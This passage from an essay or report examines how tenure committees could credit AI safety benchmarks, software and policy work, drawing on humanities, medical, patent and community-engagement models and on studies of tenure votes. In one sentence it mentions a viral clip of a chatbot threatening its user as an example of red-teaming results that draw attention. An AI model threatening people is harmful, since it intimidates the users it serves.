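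Writing even one accepted question took some expertise. The organizers tested each submission on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organizers and other experts decided whether to approve the question. But writing one of the 2,500 questions was a very different job from designing this process, and the list of dataset contributors does not show how many questions each person wrote.

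Individual credit is harder to see in the journal version, which *Nature* published in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, under the names of the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. One contributor calls this "An Unexpected Consortium Authorship" on their web page.

Institutions have recorded the article in different ways. The entry at Oxford's Big Data Institute lists only the three groups. The Leibniz Institute for Science and Mathematics Education adds its own researcher, Thorben Jansen, as a member of the consortium. The Hebrew University's record lists individuals after the groups, but in a different order from the preprint, and a committee that inferred seniority from that order would be badly wrong. Long Phan, the first name in the preprint, is the tenth individual there, and the last of the preprint's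 auditors is thirteenth.

A department that counts papers could easily give too much credit. In Colorado Springs, the article could be a "significant" publication whether the candidate had run the project or written a single question. Its citations are good evidence that people use the benchmark, but they don't show how much she contributed. She should state which group she belonged to, how many of her questions the organizers accepted, and whether she did anything else. One line in the CV is enough if she wrote one question, but she needs a letter from another organizer if she designed the review process.

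### An invented example

Suppose an assistant professor comes up for tenure with an open-source library called Lanternfish, which tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. In two years it has had 400,000 downloads, 60 citations and 35 contributors. The library and its figures are invented.

According to the registry's logs, 290,000 of the downloads were automated builds. Another 50,000 came from services that copy the entire registry. An outside project that relies on Lanternfish and tests its code 200 times a day is one user, but it would account for 146,000 downloads over two years, about half of the automated builds.

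The remaining 60,000 downloads amount to 2,500 a month. If each regular user installs the library 5 to 20 times a month, on different machines, the library has 125 to 500 regular users. This estimate depends on a guess about how often people install the library and may still count some automated downloads, so she should call it rough.

She then reads the 60 citing papers. Contributors to the library wrote 12 of them. Of the other 48, 31 ran the library and 17 cited its paper only as background. A text search finds another 90 papers that contain the word "lanternfish" without citing hers, but 50 are about the fish. Of the remaining 40, all by outsiders, 23 ran the library. She can therefore document 54 outside studies that used it. It would be wrong to multiply her citations by a rate from the coronavirus study, because that study covered another field and many commercial programs.

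The repository history shows that 23 of the 35 contributors made only small corrections and 9 added optional modules. Her doctoral student made 52% of the commits, a research software engineer 19% and the professor herself 11%. By that count she comes third. But her early design notes set out the scoring method, and the project's discussions show that she found and corrected an error that had made garbled answers look like refusals. Her dossier entry could read:

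> *Lanternfish* is an open-source library for testing whether language models refuse harmful requests. The current version has a DOI, and the accompanying paper has six authors (student first, candidate last). Outside groups ran the library in 54 studies; a list is attached, with the relevant passage from each. The registry recorded about 400,000 downloads in two years, at least 340,000 of them automated. A rough estimate is 125 to 500 regular users. The candidate devised the scoring method, designed the study that compared it with human judgement, and found and corrected a major scoring error. Her doctoral student wrote most of the code, and a research software engineer built the connections to commercial models. Another 32 people contributed modules or small corrections. The student and the engineer have approved this account of the contributions.

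This gives the committee something specific to ask about. The Computing Research Association wants expert opinion to count for more than download figures, and an outside researcher who has used the library could answer this:

> Have you or your colleagues run Lanternfish? If so, what did you use it for, what would you have used otherwise, and did you find any errors? The candidate presents the scoring method as her main contribution. How does it differ from earlier methods, and how much does the difference matter?

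An outside user probably cannot say who devised the method, but the engineer who collaborated on it can do so in a separate letter. The engineer is a better witness than the student, because the student still depends on the professor for references.

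## How other fields recognize work that is not an article

An outside researcher who has used a software library can give a tenure committee information that download figures don't provide. Scholars of literature and history reached a similar view about digital archives and research tools, and their professional associations have been writing guidance on judging such work since 2000. Medical schools, engineering colleges and universities that do research with local communities have tried other methods. All these methods deal with the same difficulty, that the usual judges don't know how to assess the work, though none was designed for AI safety.

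### Judging digital work in its own medium

The Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents scholars of languages and literature, first approved guidelines for digital work in May 2000. In the 2012 version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Work in Digital Humanities and Digital Media*, the MLA told committees to review a project in the medium it was made for. An interactive map of a novel's settings, for example, loses most of its point if the committee sees only screenshots. The American Historical Association (2015) gave the same advice in its guidelines on digital history and added that evaluators can learn how well a project works only by using it.

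To use a benchmark in this sense, a referee would run it on at least one model and read some of the questions alongside the scored answers. She might then find scoring errors that nobody could detect from a table of results.

Both associations wanted reviewers who knew the kind of work under review. The MLA suggested looking for them in other departments or universities if necessary, and the historians' committee recommended a directory of people qualified to act as outside reviewers. A similar directory for AI evaluation would help small departments.

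The MLA also thought committees should give projects that combine research, teaching and service "proportional credit in more than one relevant area". An assistant professor could claim research credit for designing a benchmark and service credit for answering its users, and ask the committee to split three years of corrections between the two. The Computing Research Association's 2025 guidance puts most of that upkeep under service. Because the MLA did not explain how to work out the proportions, a sceptical committee could still count most of the project as service.

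In return, candidates have to explain more about their work, including its theoretical basis and their part in it. The MLA also tells them to explain where they published, since conference proceedings are prestigious in computer science but count for less in the humanities. A philosopher who publishes on AI safety at NeurIPS needs that explanation more than a computer scientist does.

The American Historical Association mostly left the hardest questions for departments to consider. These include, for instance, how to evaluate sophisticated tools as scholarship, how to handle projects that are never finished, and how to credit grants won through rigorous peer review. Credit for a grant could help someone whose tool has no paper, because specialists may have examined her proposal. However, they would have approved only a plan, so somebody still has to check the finished tool.

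The MLA replaced its guidelines for evaluating digital scholarship in September 2024. *New MLA "Guidelines for Evaluating Digital Scholarship"* (Liu, 2024) lists new advice on peer review, digital service and "evergreen" work, presumably projects that their makers keep up to date. The new guidelines also cover people whose jobs are part scholar and part staff, which describes many research software engineers.

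### Peer review after publication

The American Historical Association broadened its focus from digital projects to work of every kind in its *Guidelines for Broadening the Definition of Historical Scholarship* (2023). It objected that universities had traditionally treated reference books, opinion pieces and expert testimony as service. It wanted departments to give scholarly credit for writing briefing papers, testifying to legislatures and taking part in the work of regulatory agencies. These activities make up much of what an academic adviser on AI policy does.

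Nobody referees testimony before a witness delivers it, so the association proposed reviewing such work afterwards, as part of the promotion process. A department can require the candidate to write a short memo relating the work to existing scholarship. If the form has no room for citations, she must be willing to show evaluators her sources. The association suggested five categories for the review, which departments can combine as the work requires:

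- **Genre and dissemination:** what form the work takes, how it circulates, and why that form suits it
- **Argument and documentation:** whether the candidate represents her sources fairly, including those that go against her
- **Impact and influence:** what she claims the work achieved, and on what evidence
- **Current and future trajectory:** what state an unfinished project has reached
- **Collaboration:** how the team worked and what the candidate did

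The trajectory category would help people who maintain benchmarks. The candidate describes the project at the start and end of the review period and accounts for all the new work in between. She might report that her test had 600 questions when she joined the university, and that she has since withdrawn 80, written 200 and added a check for contamination. The association accepts that some institutions will emphasize the new work and others the product as a whole.

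The association argues that influence usually matches quality when scholars write for one another, but that public work can also spread through marketing, money, sensational presentation or appeals to prejudice. It therefore wants evaluators to examine how a candidate gained her influence. This is good advice for red teaming, where a clip of a chatbot threatening its user may attract far more attention than a careful measurement of how often that happens.

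External letters already provide review after publication, but their writers judge a whole career at the end of probation. A separate review can concentrate on one project and take place earlier. The association suggests staggered assessment, which would be useful for a benchmark that models soon saturate. A reviewer who ran the benchmark in the candidate's third year, while leading models still failed it, could record why it mattered. Separate reviews would also add unpaid work for reviewers, whom the Computing Research Association already considers overburdened.

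Other humanities associations have taken similar positions. In 2022 the MLA published criteria for publicly engaged scholarship that Inside Higher Ed summarized as scope and impact, form and dissemination, existing and future results, and collaboration. The American Academy of Religion's guidelines (AAR, 2025) list policy briefs, government consulting and expert testimony among the forms of public scholarship.

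### What humanities departments did with the advice

Most humanities departments had not written the advice into their own rules by 2017. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Incorporating the Digital* estimates from a survey that year that 20% of humanities departments had formal guidelines on how to judge digital publications in tenure and promotion cases. In English the share was 32%. More humanities departments employed a digital humanities specialist (27%) than had such guidelines.

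Public work counted for even less. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Other Department Policies and Practices*, 11% of departments called public humanities "very important" or "essential" for tenure. At research institutions, 91% considered publications essential. These may be the latest national figures, since *The Academic Humanities Today* (Bradburn, Townsend and colleagues, 2025) does not list tenure criteria among the six main topics of the 2023–24 survey.

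By 2023 the American Historical Association acknowledged that departments had adopted its earlier recommendations unevenly. Booth (2024), in *Just Not That into You*, collected thirteen sets of guidelines for digital scholarship issued since 2000. She thinks professional associations keep writing new ones partly because the people who control tenure resist them. In her view, the guidelines help candidates but go "largely unheard" in the disciplines. The historian Gregory Smoak, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Reward historians for doing public-facing work, AHA says*, saw "incremental" progress after 2010 but still heard colleagues call public work a possible "career killer".

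The advice has helped at least one candidate, Ryan Cordell, who won tenure at Northeastern University with a dossier of articles, grants and digital projects. A book in progress played little part. He explains in *A DH Dossier* that, as soon as he arrived, he began discussing with his chairs and deans what would count toward tenure. Guidelines from the MLA and the American Historical Association supported his case, and his department revised its tenure rules. He did not have to produce both a book and a major digital project.

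Northeastern had hired Cordell for digital humanities, so his colleagues already had a reason to want such work. He also had articles, and an outsider cannot tell how much the projects added to his tenure case. Still, his experience shows the value of settling, years before the vote, how such work will count. He noticed that universities worry about being the first to change, and he published his statements so that later candidates could point to a precedent.

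### Separate tracks in medicine and engineering

Many medical schools have separate promotion tracks for doctors who mainly treat patients or teach, because these doctors would do badly in a review centred on laboratory research. On these tracks, a new clinical service or curriculum can be a main achievement. The University of Toronto's medical faculty also recognizes "creative professional activity", which includes professional innovation, exemplary practice and contributions to the development of a profession. A doctor who leads the writing of a national treatment guideline could use that category. An academic who helps to write a code of practice for AI companies does comparable work, but has to present it as research or service if her university has no such category.

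Jobs on a separate track are often less secure. At West Virginia University's engineering college, research-track faculty can be promoted on their research, but they cannot get tenure. The college may pay their salaries at first but normally expects them to support themselves from outside funding after two or three years, according to the university's *Promotion and Tenure Guidelines*.

Stanford has tried an annotated CV, which does not require a separate track. Steven Goodman of its medical school described it to the National Academies workshop. Researchers can note on it whether their code, data or protocols are public, and describe reproducibility checks and other people's reuse of their materials. A safety researcher who lists a dataset could add two sentences explaining who had used it and what they had found.

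### Patents and companies

In 2014, Paul Sanberg and colleagues urged universities to count patents and commercialization toward tenure and promotion. A coalition of universities called Promotion and Tenure – Innovation and Entrepreneurship has since made a similar case. Laurie Leshin told the National Academies workshop that West Virginia University treats business plans and other entrepreneurial artifacts as documents that reviewers can evaluate.

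West Virginia University's engineering college places inventions, patents and other entrepreneurial activities in the last of its four research categories. The college expects tenure-track faculty to make significant contributions over time in the other three, which are publications, funding and graduate supervision. A patent can strengthen a case there, but it would be hard to use one in place of papers. However, the university lets the college's departments add items or assign weights to them with higher approval, so a department could propose adding benchmarks and software.

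Commercial work provides evidence from outside the university. A patent examiner checks whether an invention is new and non-obvious to a specialist, and a sale shows that somebody wants it, but a committee cannot judge from either how much the work has advanced knowledge.

Some academics still hide such work. Dominic Packer of Lehigh University told the National Academies workshop about a junior professor who co-founded a successful start-up and was advised "never to tell" colleagues, because they might doubt the professor's commitment to academic work. The professor later won a major national scientific award. Packer concluded that entrepreneurship does not compromise scholarly standards, but one success shows only that the two are compatible. A National Science Foundation grant commits Lehigh to testing ways to value translational work, which turns research into practical uses, as highly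 as fundamental research.

### Research with communities

Community-engaged scholarship is research that academics do with people outside the university, such as residents or a local charity. The University of Iowa assesses its process, product and impact. In a University of Southern California project, also described at the National Academies workshop, more than 30 faculty, staff and students studied extreme heat in Los Angeles over three years. Under Iowa's scheme, the process would include how they worked with residents, and the products would include the mapping tools they built. The impact would include changes in policy and the more than 1,000 street trees that the team and its partners planted.

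Judging the quality of policy advice separately from its effect protects a candidate whose good advice had no visible effect. If a government rejects her recommendations on testing AI models, a committee can still ask whether she consulted the right people and wrote a sound report.

The University of Oklahoma uses eight characteristics of excellence, including preparation, rigour, community engagement, effective dissemination and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility could be relevant to red teaming, because a researcher who gives a company time to fix a dangerous flaw may publish later than one who does not. A committee that considers only papers will not see the reason for the delay.

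The University at Buffalo's 2024 change is more conditional than Leshin's summary suggested. Under the new rules, civic engagement "can be evaluated as research, when appropriate", provided that it draws on the candidate's academic expertise and is subject to expert review. Candidates can also use reports and evaluation studies to show the impact of their research, according to the university's *Summary of Major Changes*.

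The University at Buffalo now also seeks letters from evaluators outside academia and at universities beyond the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities. The department chair must explain how and why the department chose each evaluator, so later readers will know why it asked a regulator, for example, for an opinion. The university first applied the rules to cases considered in autumn 2025, so few candidates can have gone through them yet.

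### The four models compared

| Model | What can count | Who judges | Main standard | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and history | Digital projects, tools, testimony and briefing papers | Specialists in the form, from elsewhere if necessary | Scholarly quality, judged in the original medium and, if necessary, after publication | 20% of humanities departments had formal guidelines for digital publications in 2017 |
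| Medicine | Clinical innovation, teaching and professional guidelines | Promotion committees and professional peers | Excellence in the work the person was hired to do | Many schools have separate tracks, often without tenure |
| Patents and companies | Inventions, start-ups and business plans | Promotion committees, with evidence from patent offices and customers | Novelty and practical use | In West Virginia's engineering college, a supplement to papers, funding and supervision |
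| Community engagement | Research with outside partners, and its results | Academics and, at Buffalo, experts outside universities | Process, product and impact at Iowa; eight characteristics at Oklahoma | Buffalo's rules first applied in autumn 2025 |

### Which features suit AI safety work

The humanities model suits a benchmark best. A reviewer can run the test early, before models saturate it, and the candidate can report later changes without presenting each one as a new publication. Iowa's criteria would suit only some benchmarks. If a researcher worked with nurses to test whether chatbots give safe medical advice, the quality of that collaboration would affect the quality of the test, but it would matter much less for a set of chemistry questions written by a few specialists. Patents are a poor fit because a benchmark is most useful when every laboratory can run it freely and compare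 results.

More of these ideas could apply to software tools. The MLA's proportional credit accounts for a person who both invents a measurement and spends years supporting its users. West Virginia's acceptance of business plans is a useful precedent for asking a committee to evaluate a design document, such as one that works out how an evaluation library should score answers. Commercial success is a less reliable guide, because the most likely customers for a safety tool are the companies whose models it tests, and they may prefer a tool that makes their models look good.

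Reviewing an advisory report in its own medium adds little, because it is already a text. Its author would gain more from the historians' explanatory memo and Buffalo's wider choice of letter writers. With a category like Toronto's, she would also not have to argue that a set of recommendations is original research. Confidential advice remains a problem, because the historians expect candidates to share their sources with evaluators, and a government adviser may have no right to do so.

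A separate track would suit people who maintain a benchmark or tool, because the university could hire them for that work and promote them for doing it well. The track is riskier for researchers whose findings may embarrass AI companies. If they have to raise their own salaries and those companies fund much of the research in their field, they may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Tenure is meant to protect them from that pressure.

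## Whether new rules change tenure decisions

A university can adopt any of these models and still grant tenure to the same kinds of people. Committee members may judge cases as they did before, outside referees work at universities with other rules, and candidates may not trust the change enough to rely on it. Many new rules broaden the criteria for tenure, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how anyone votes.

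### Worcester Polytechnic's promotion figures

The most encouraging figures come from WPI. On Laurie Leshin's first day as president, a faculty survey showed that no women were satisfied with the promotion process. WPI then spent four years rewriting its criteria. Leshin told the National Academies workshop in October 2025 that WPI promoted three times as many people, and six times as many women, in the three years after the change as in the three years before. Women received 55% of the later promotions.

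These figures imply that more men were promoted too. If WPI had promoted 10 people in the earlier period, about 3 would have been women and 7 men. In the later period it would have promoted 30, of whom 16 or 17 would have been women and 13 or 14 men.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the new criteria caused the rise. The number of promotions depends on how many people apply, and Leshin's figures do not include applications. Associate professors who had put off applying may all have applied at once, in which case promotions would fall again when the backlog cleared. Four years of discussion may also have led department heads to encourage women they had overlooked, and could have done so without a new definition of scholarship. The numbers are also small, so a rise from two women to twelve is sixfold.

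Better evidence would include the share of applicants who succeeded and the trend at similar universities in the same years. It would also help people who build software or benchmarks to know whether successful candidates relied on newly recognized kinds of work or had enough papers to succeed under the old rules. WPI's reform covered promotion to full professor, so even complete figures would be weak evidence about tenure. David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine complained at the same workshop that scientists discussing research assessment often fail to examine data or consider causes.

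### Old habits under new rules

Steven Goodman told the workshop that Stanford's medical school forbids publication statistics in promotion files and removes any that candidates include. Senior faculty have to discuss one or two significant papers instead. But referees do not usually follow the rule, and some departments still use the statistics to decide whom to put forward.

Departments choose their candidates before the school reviews the files, so a researcher with a valuable software library but few citations may never reach the committee that has to ignore citations. Goodman said nobody had checked across the institution whether departmental criteria matched the school's principles. He was speaking as an insider and did not say how many people were affected, but researchers could be screened out this way wherever departments act first.

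Michael Dougherty described how his psychology department at the University of Maryland, College Park, overhauled its hiring, annual merit reviews, tenure criteria and funding. The department dropped citation counts and journal impact factors and concentrated on rigour, transparency and substantive contributions. Changing hiring as well should help, because a new professor then joins colleagues who have already agreed to value the way she works. Almesha Campbell of Jackson State University reported that some workshop participants wanted universities to revise annual reviews first, since a poor one can cause trouble at tenure time. Dougherty said that faculty respond well when they have support, but he gave no tenure results, and his department does not control the outside referees or the later committees.

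Committees also cannot apply a new rule to work that candidates leave out of their dossiers. The Lehigh professor who was advised to hide a start-up could not get credit for it while following that advice. Similarly, a safety researcher who hears that committees dislike policy work may leave a year of advising a regulator out of her research statement. Her committee then never votes on that work, and her colleagues still believe it would not have counted.

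Written rules have some effect on tenure reviews. Rich Carter of Oregon State University, who helps to lead the coalition for crediting innovation and entrepreneurship, overstated the case when he told the workshop that "culture trumps strategy and rules every single time." Under Stanford's rule, senior faculty must at least write about the content of a paper, and Ryan Cordell could cite written guidelines in support of his digital projects at Northeastern.

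### Letters from universities with other rules

A university whose departments follow its new rules still asks outside reviewers for letters. Asked about the biggest barriers to reform, Goodman pointed to these letters, because their writers often rely on conventional metrics.

If one university starts to credit benchmarks while its peers still count papers, referees will compare its candidate with people at their own institutions and may find her record thin. The credit also helps her less if she wants to move, since another employer may ignore it. She therefore still has good reason to write the usual number of papers. Every university might prefer that all of them credit benchmarks, but none gains much by going first. The first might even lose, because university rankings still reward publication metrics, as Elyse Aurbach of Michigan State University observed.

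A funder can act alone more easily because it runs its own reviews. Anna Hatch described how the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large funder of biomedical research, replaces journal names with article identifiers in its competitions and generally assesses the latest preprint of a paper. Funders have limited influence on careers, though. The Center for Open Science's *Are reproducibility and open science starting to matter* argues that journals and funders can encourage openness only indirectly if tenure depends solely on grants and the volume and prestige of publications.

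Letters also vary for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024) analysed 995 letters and concluded that they reflect characteristics of the reviewers (*External Review Letters in Academic Promotion and Tenure Decisions*). According to UC Merced's *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think*, junior professors usually have little or no control over who writes their letters, which leaves a good deal to chance. Candidates at Virginia have more influence because they can suggest reviewers. Chance probably matters more for candidates with unusual records, because reviewers are likely to disagree more about a software library than about a paper at a leading conference.

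Scholars who agree to write tenure letters are not a representative sample of their field. Weyland (2019) argues in *Promotion Letters* that scholars' reluctance to write critical letters affects who agrees to write at all. Someone who thinks software should not count toward tenure might decline, which would help the candidate unless her committee took the refusal as a bad sign.

Referees can take a broader view of a candidate's work before their own universities change their rules. *A guide for writing anti-racist tenure and promotion letters* urges them to broaden their view of excellence and to recognize the mentoring that falls disproportionately on Black faculty. A referee could similarly support an evaluation tool by explaining what it made possible, even if her own department would count only the paper about it. Such referees may also become easier to find, because Carter's coalition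 is working with the National Academy of Inventors on a searchable database of reviewers, much like the directory that historians proposed.

### What studies of real votes have found

A research group that includes Christiane Spitzmueller and Juan Madera has studied promotion and tenure votes, mainly to look for racial disparities. One of its studies covered nearly 1,600 cases at five American universities. Inside Higher Ed reports that in collegewide committees, which vote after departments and before provosts, the group found that Black and Hispanic candidates received 7% more negative votes than white and Asian candidates and were 44% less likely to get unanimous support. It reports that the group found no racial disparities in departments' recommendations or provosts' decisions. *Underrepresented minority faculty in the USA face a double standard* (Masters-Waage, Spitzmueller and colleagues,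 2024) also found that women from these minorities were treated less unequally when their external letters contained more about their scholarship.

A collegewide committee is also where a benchmark is most likely to need explaining, because its members usually come from several disciplines. The result on letters suggests that a referee's emphasis can affect votes. But the study compared groups of people, so it is not evidence that committees undervalue particular kinds of work.

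The group's next study came closer to testing how a procedure affects votes. Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, examined 1,804 decisions at six universities. In 906, at least one colleague in the same department was seeking the same rank in the same year, and in the other 898 the candidate came up alone. Candidates have little control over whether a colleague comes up at the same time, so the comparison resembles an experiment. The two groups had similar research records and had spent the same time in their previous rank on average, although candidates considered together had more department voters.

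After adjusting for these and other differences, the researchers found that Black and Hispanic candidates received on average 9% fewer negative votes from their departments when a colleague was also under review. They calculated that this made promotion 16.2% more likely. Their explanation is that people who judge a candidate alone have no point of reference and fall back on whatever is easiest to interpret. They cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which participants who judged a hypothetical employee alone relied more on gender stereotypes, while those who could compare employees relied more on past performance.

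The same thing could happen with unfamiliar work. Committee members who have never assessed the maker of a benchmark may count her papers instead, because they have nothing to compare the benchmark with. An earlier candidate's published dossier, or published statements like Cordell's, could give them a comparison. This is an extrapolation from studies of race and gender, none of which involved judging benchmarks.

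Masters-Waage and colleagues also surveyed 285 professors who had served on promotion and tenure committees. Only 17% thought joint evaluation would help minority candidates, while 43% thought separate evaluation would. Most were therefore wrong about a process they had taken part in, so surveys that ask professors how much their institutions value policy reports or software may also be unreliable.

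None of these studies examines software, benchmarks or policy work separately. The 2026 study, for example, measures research by h-index and grants. The records needed to do this may already exist. *Center for Excellence in Faculty Advancement (CEFA)*, by Spitzmueller, Madera and colleagues, describes a consortium of 12 universities that has collected over 2,000 candidates' portfolios and 10,000 external letters. Researchers could mark which portfolios include software or government advice and compare the votes on candidates with similar publications. They would have to account for the possibility that people who build popular tools also write better papers.

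An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could send each professor one of two invented dossiers, identical except that one candidate has ten papers and the other has eight papers and a widely used evaluation library. If the professors came from several disciplines, the results would also show which disciplines give the library the least credit.

### What AI safety academics say about their incentives

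Without such data, the best evidence about AI safety comes from a few academics' accounts of their own field. In *AI x-risk reduction*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger explained why he had accepted a tenure-track post at Cambridge. He estimated that an academic could train about ten new researchers in five years, while someone in industry could train about three. He also thought that a professor could advocate more freely than a technology company's employee, and he valued the job security of tenure. He did not mention promotion criteria as a drawback. His main doubt was whether advanced AI would arrive before training people had produced enough benefit to justify the time.

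Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the risk of human extinction from AI had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers" if they discussed it. That fear was about the subject of their research, so rules that credited more kinds of output would not have removed it. A department that gave full credit for benchmarks could still have rejected a candidate whose subject it thought absurd, even if she had published only conventional papers.

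The taboo seems to have weakened. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Others in the article give different reasons for leaving universities. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organization FAR.AI, says academic computer science is not structured to support training frontier models, which takes more than 100,000 specialized processors. Krueger says many researchers believe they must join a company to work on the best models, though access varies even inside companies. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says publishing is too slow, since even the fastest conferences take about three months.

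A tenure rule could help academics publish faster, though no rule can provide processors or access to a company's model. If a department gave credit for a good technical report, an assistant professor could publish her results while the model was still in use, and they would count toward tenure without first being accepted by a conference.

Safety researchers also disagree about whether academic incentives improve their work. The opening post of the online discussion *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that the need to publish makes people turn vague worries into concrete problems. A critic replies that this pressure makes them study current systems and small, solvable questions while avoiding the central difficulty. Both could be right about different projects. Credit for benchmarks would not resolve the disagreement, because a benchmark can also address a small, solvable question.

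Another participant suggests that the safety community should supply benchmarks and problem statements and leave academics to solve them. This would suit academics who want to publish papers, but it would repeat an old division of labour in machine learning, in which people who beat a benchmark got more credit than those who built it.

Some people in the field doubt that tenure criteria are the main constraint on research in computer science. They say that most assistant professors in leading departments get tenure and that the hardest part is getting hired. They also say that teaching and administration limit research more than tenure criteria do, and continue after tenure. These are informal impressions without good data. If they are right, changing hiring criteria would matter more than changing tenure criteria. The Computing Research Association's 2015 hiring advice did not mention artifacts.

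Tenure criteria may still have influence even if most candidates succeed. Assistant professors know what their committees want and have about six years to produce it, while people who would rather build tools may leave for industry or never apply. Marcia McNutt of the National Academy of Sciences told the workshop that the years before tenure encourage conformity. She cited evidence that researchers' publication rates peak before tenure and level off afterwards.

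### Declarations, coalitions and the Dutch programme

Reformers have tried to spare any one institution from having to go first by getting many to commit to the same changes. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) began in 2013 with 18 recommendations. It urges institutions to look beyond journal metrics and consider the value of all research outputs, which would include software and datasets. DORA also collects examples of reformed promotion practices, so departments do not have to write their own rules from scratch. But Stanford's experience suggests that a university could sign the declaration while its departments kept using journal metrics.

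The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a 2022 European agreement, asks more of its members. They commit to recognizing diverse contributions, relying mainly on expert judgement, and ending inappropriate uses of journal impact factors and the h-index. They must also write action plans and report on them within five years. Elizabeth Gadd of Loughborough University, then a vice-chair of the coalition, told the workshop that the agreement had nearly 900 signatories by October 2025.

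That number counts the organizations that made the promise. The first five-year reports should arrive around 2027, and even those will be the members' own accounts of what they did. Gadd said that principles were less important than practice and that evaluators without training would keep their old habits. She also said researchers had only recently begun to study whether new methods, such as CVs in which candidates describe their contributions in prose, work better.

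In 2019, Dutch universities and research funders set out a national programme called Recognition and Rewards, which aims to let academics build careers on different combinations of research, teaching, leadership and work with society. Utrecht University, for example, announced in 2021 that it would stop using journal impact factors in hiring and promotion. The written rules have clearly changed, but this does not show that Dutch committees now choose different people.

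### Standards, popularity, time and extra duties

Many academics worry that broader criteria will lower standards. Joel Baumgart of Emory University expected faculty to defend the system that had promoted them, and thought top researchers needed to hear that their work "can go on as it is." Leshin responds that WPI set out to "broaden the bar" for good scholarship without lowering it, and still required candidates to show impact outside the university.

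That answer is convincing only if somebody can judge the new work as rigorously as the old. A committee that accepts a software library because nobody present can read the code has lowered its standard. Replacing numbers with prose can also introduce new biases. *Enhancing equity within the promotions dossier evaluation* warns that evaluators can be influenced by the language, length and readability of a candidate's statement, and by the candidate's willingness to self-promote. It suggests standard templates for reference letters. These could include a question for every referee about whether they have run the candidate's benchmark.

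Another objection is that committees will mistake popularity for merit. Downloads and stars are easy to inflate, but article-based assessment has the same weakness. The political scientist Munger complains in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that a bad study that goes viral "still counts for the tenure packet." As with policy advice, the best protection is to judge use and quality separately.

Goodman described the time that careful judgement takes as an obvious problem that people avoid discussing. Counting papers takes a minute, while installing and testing a software library takes perhaps a day. Keith Yamamoto of the University of California, San Francisco, suggested that small groups of experts should assess candidates instead of committees representing the whole university. The experts would need less explanation, but in a field as small as AI safety they might be the candidate's friends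 or rivals, so it would be sensible to include some people from outside the field.

Munger says many academics privately admit they barely read because they are too busy writing papers, and he hopes AI will free some of their time. But candidates can use the same tools to produce more work, so their files may grow as fast as the time available to read them. Limiting each candidate to five selected works, as the University of Virginia does for highlighted items, would more reliably leave reviewers time to read.

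The last objection is that broader criteria will add to everyone's duties. An online participant at the workshop called this the "five-legged sheep" problem, a term used in the Netherlands for expecting one person to be good at everything. Goodman replied that university leaders must make clear that the new criteria are alternative routes to success and that nobody has to follow them all. Dougherty said his institution had written this into its guidelines.

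The worry is still reasonable. Gadd observed that institutions tend to add new criteria without removing old ones. She also thought that institutions should treat some good practices, such as open science, as minimum standards, penalizing neglect rather than rewarding compliance. A department could apply this by expecting everyone to release the code behind a paper and giving credit only for building tools that other researchers rely on.

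An optional achievement can become an expectation when candidates compete. If two assistant professors come up for tenure together with ten good papers each and one also has a popular software library, the other may look weaker, even though building one was optional. A department can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance how much other work a library replaces. In Colorado Springs, where an "excellent" research rating takes 15 refereed publications, the faculty could agree to count a widely used safety tool as, say, three of them.
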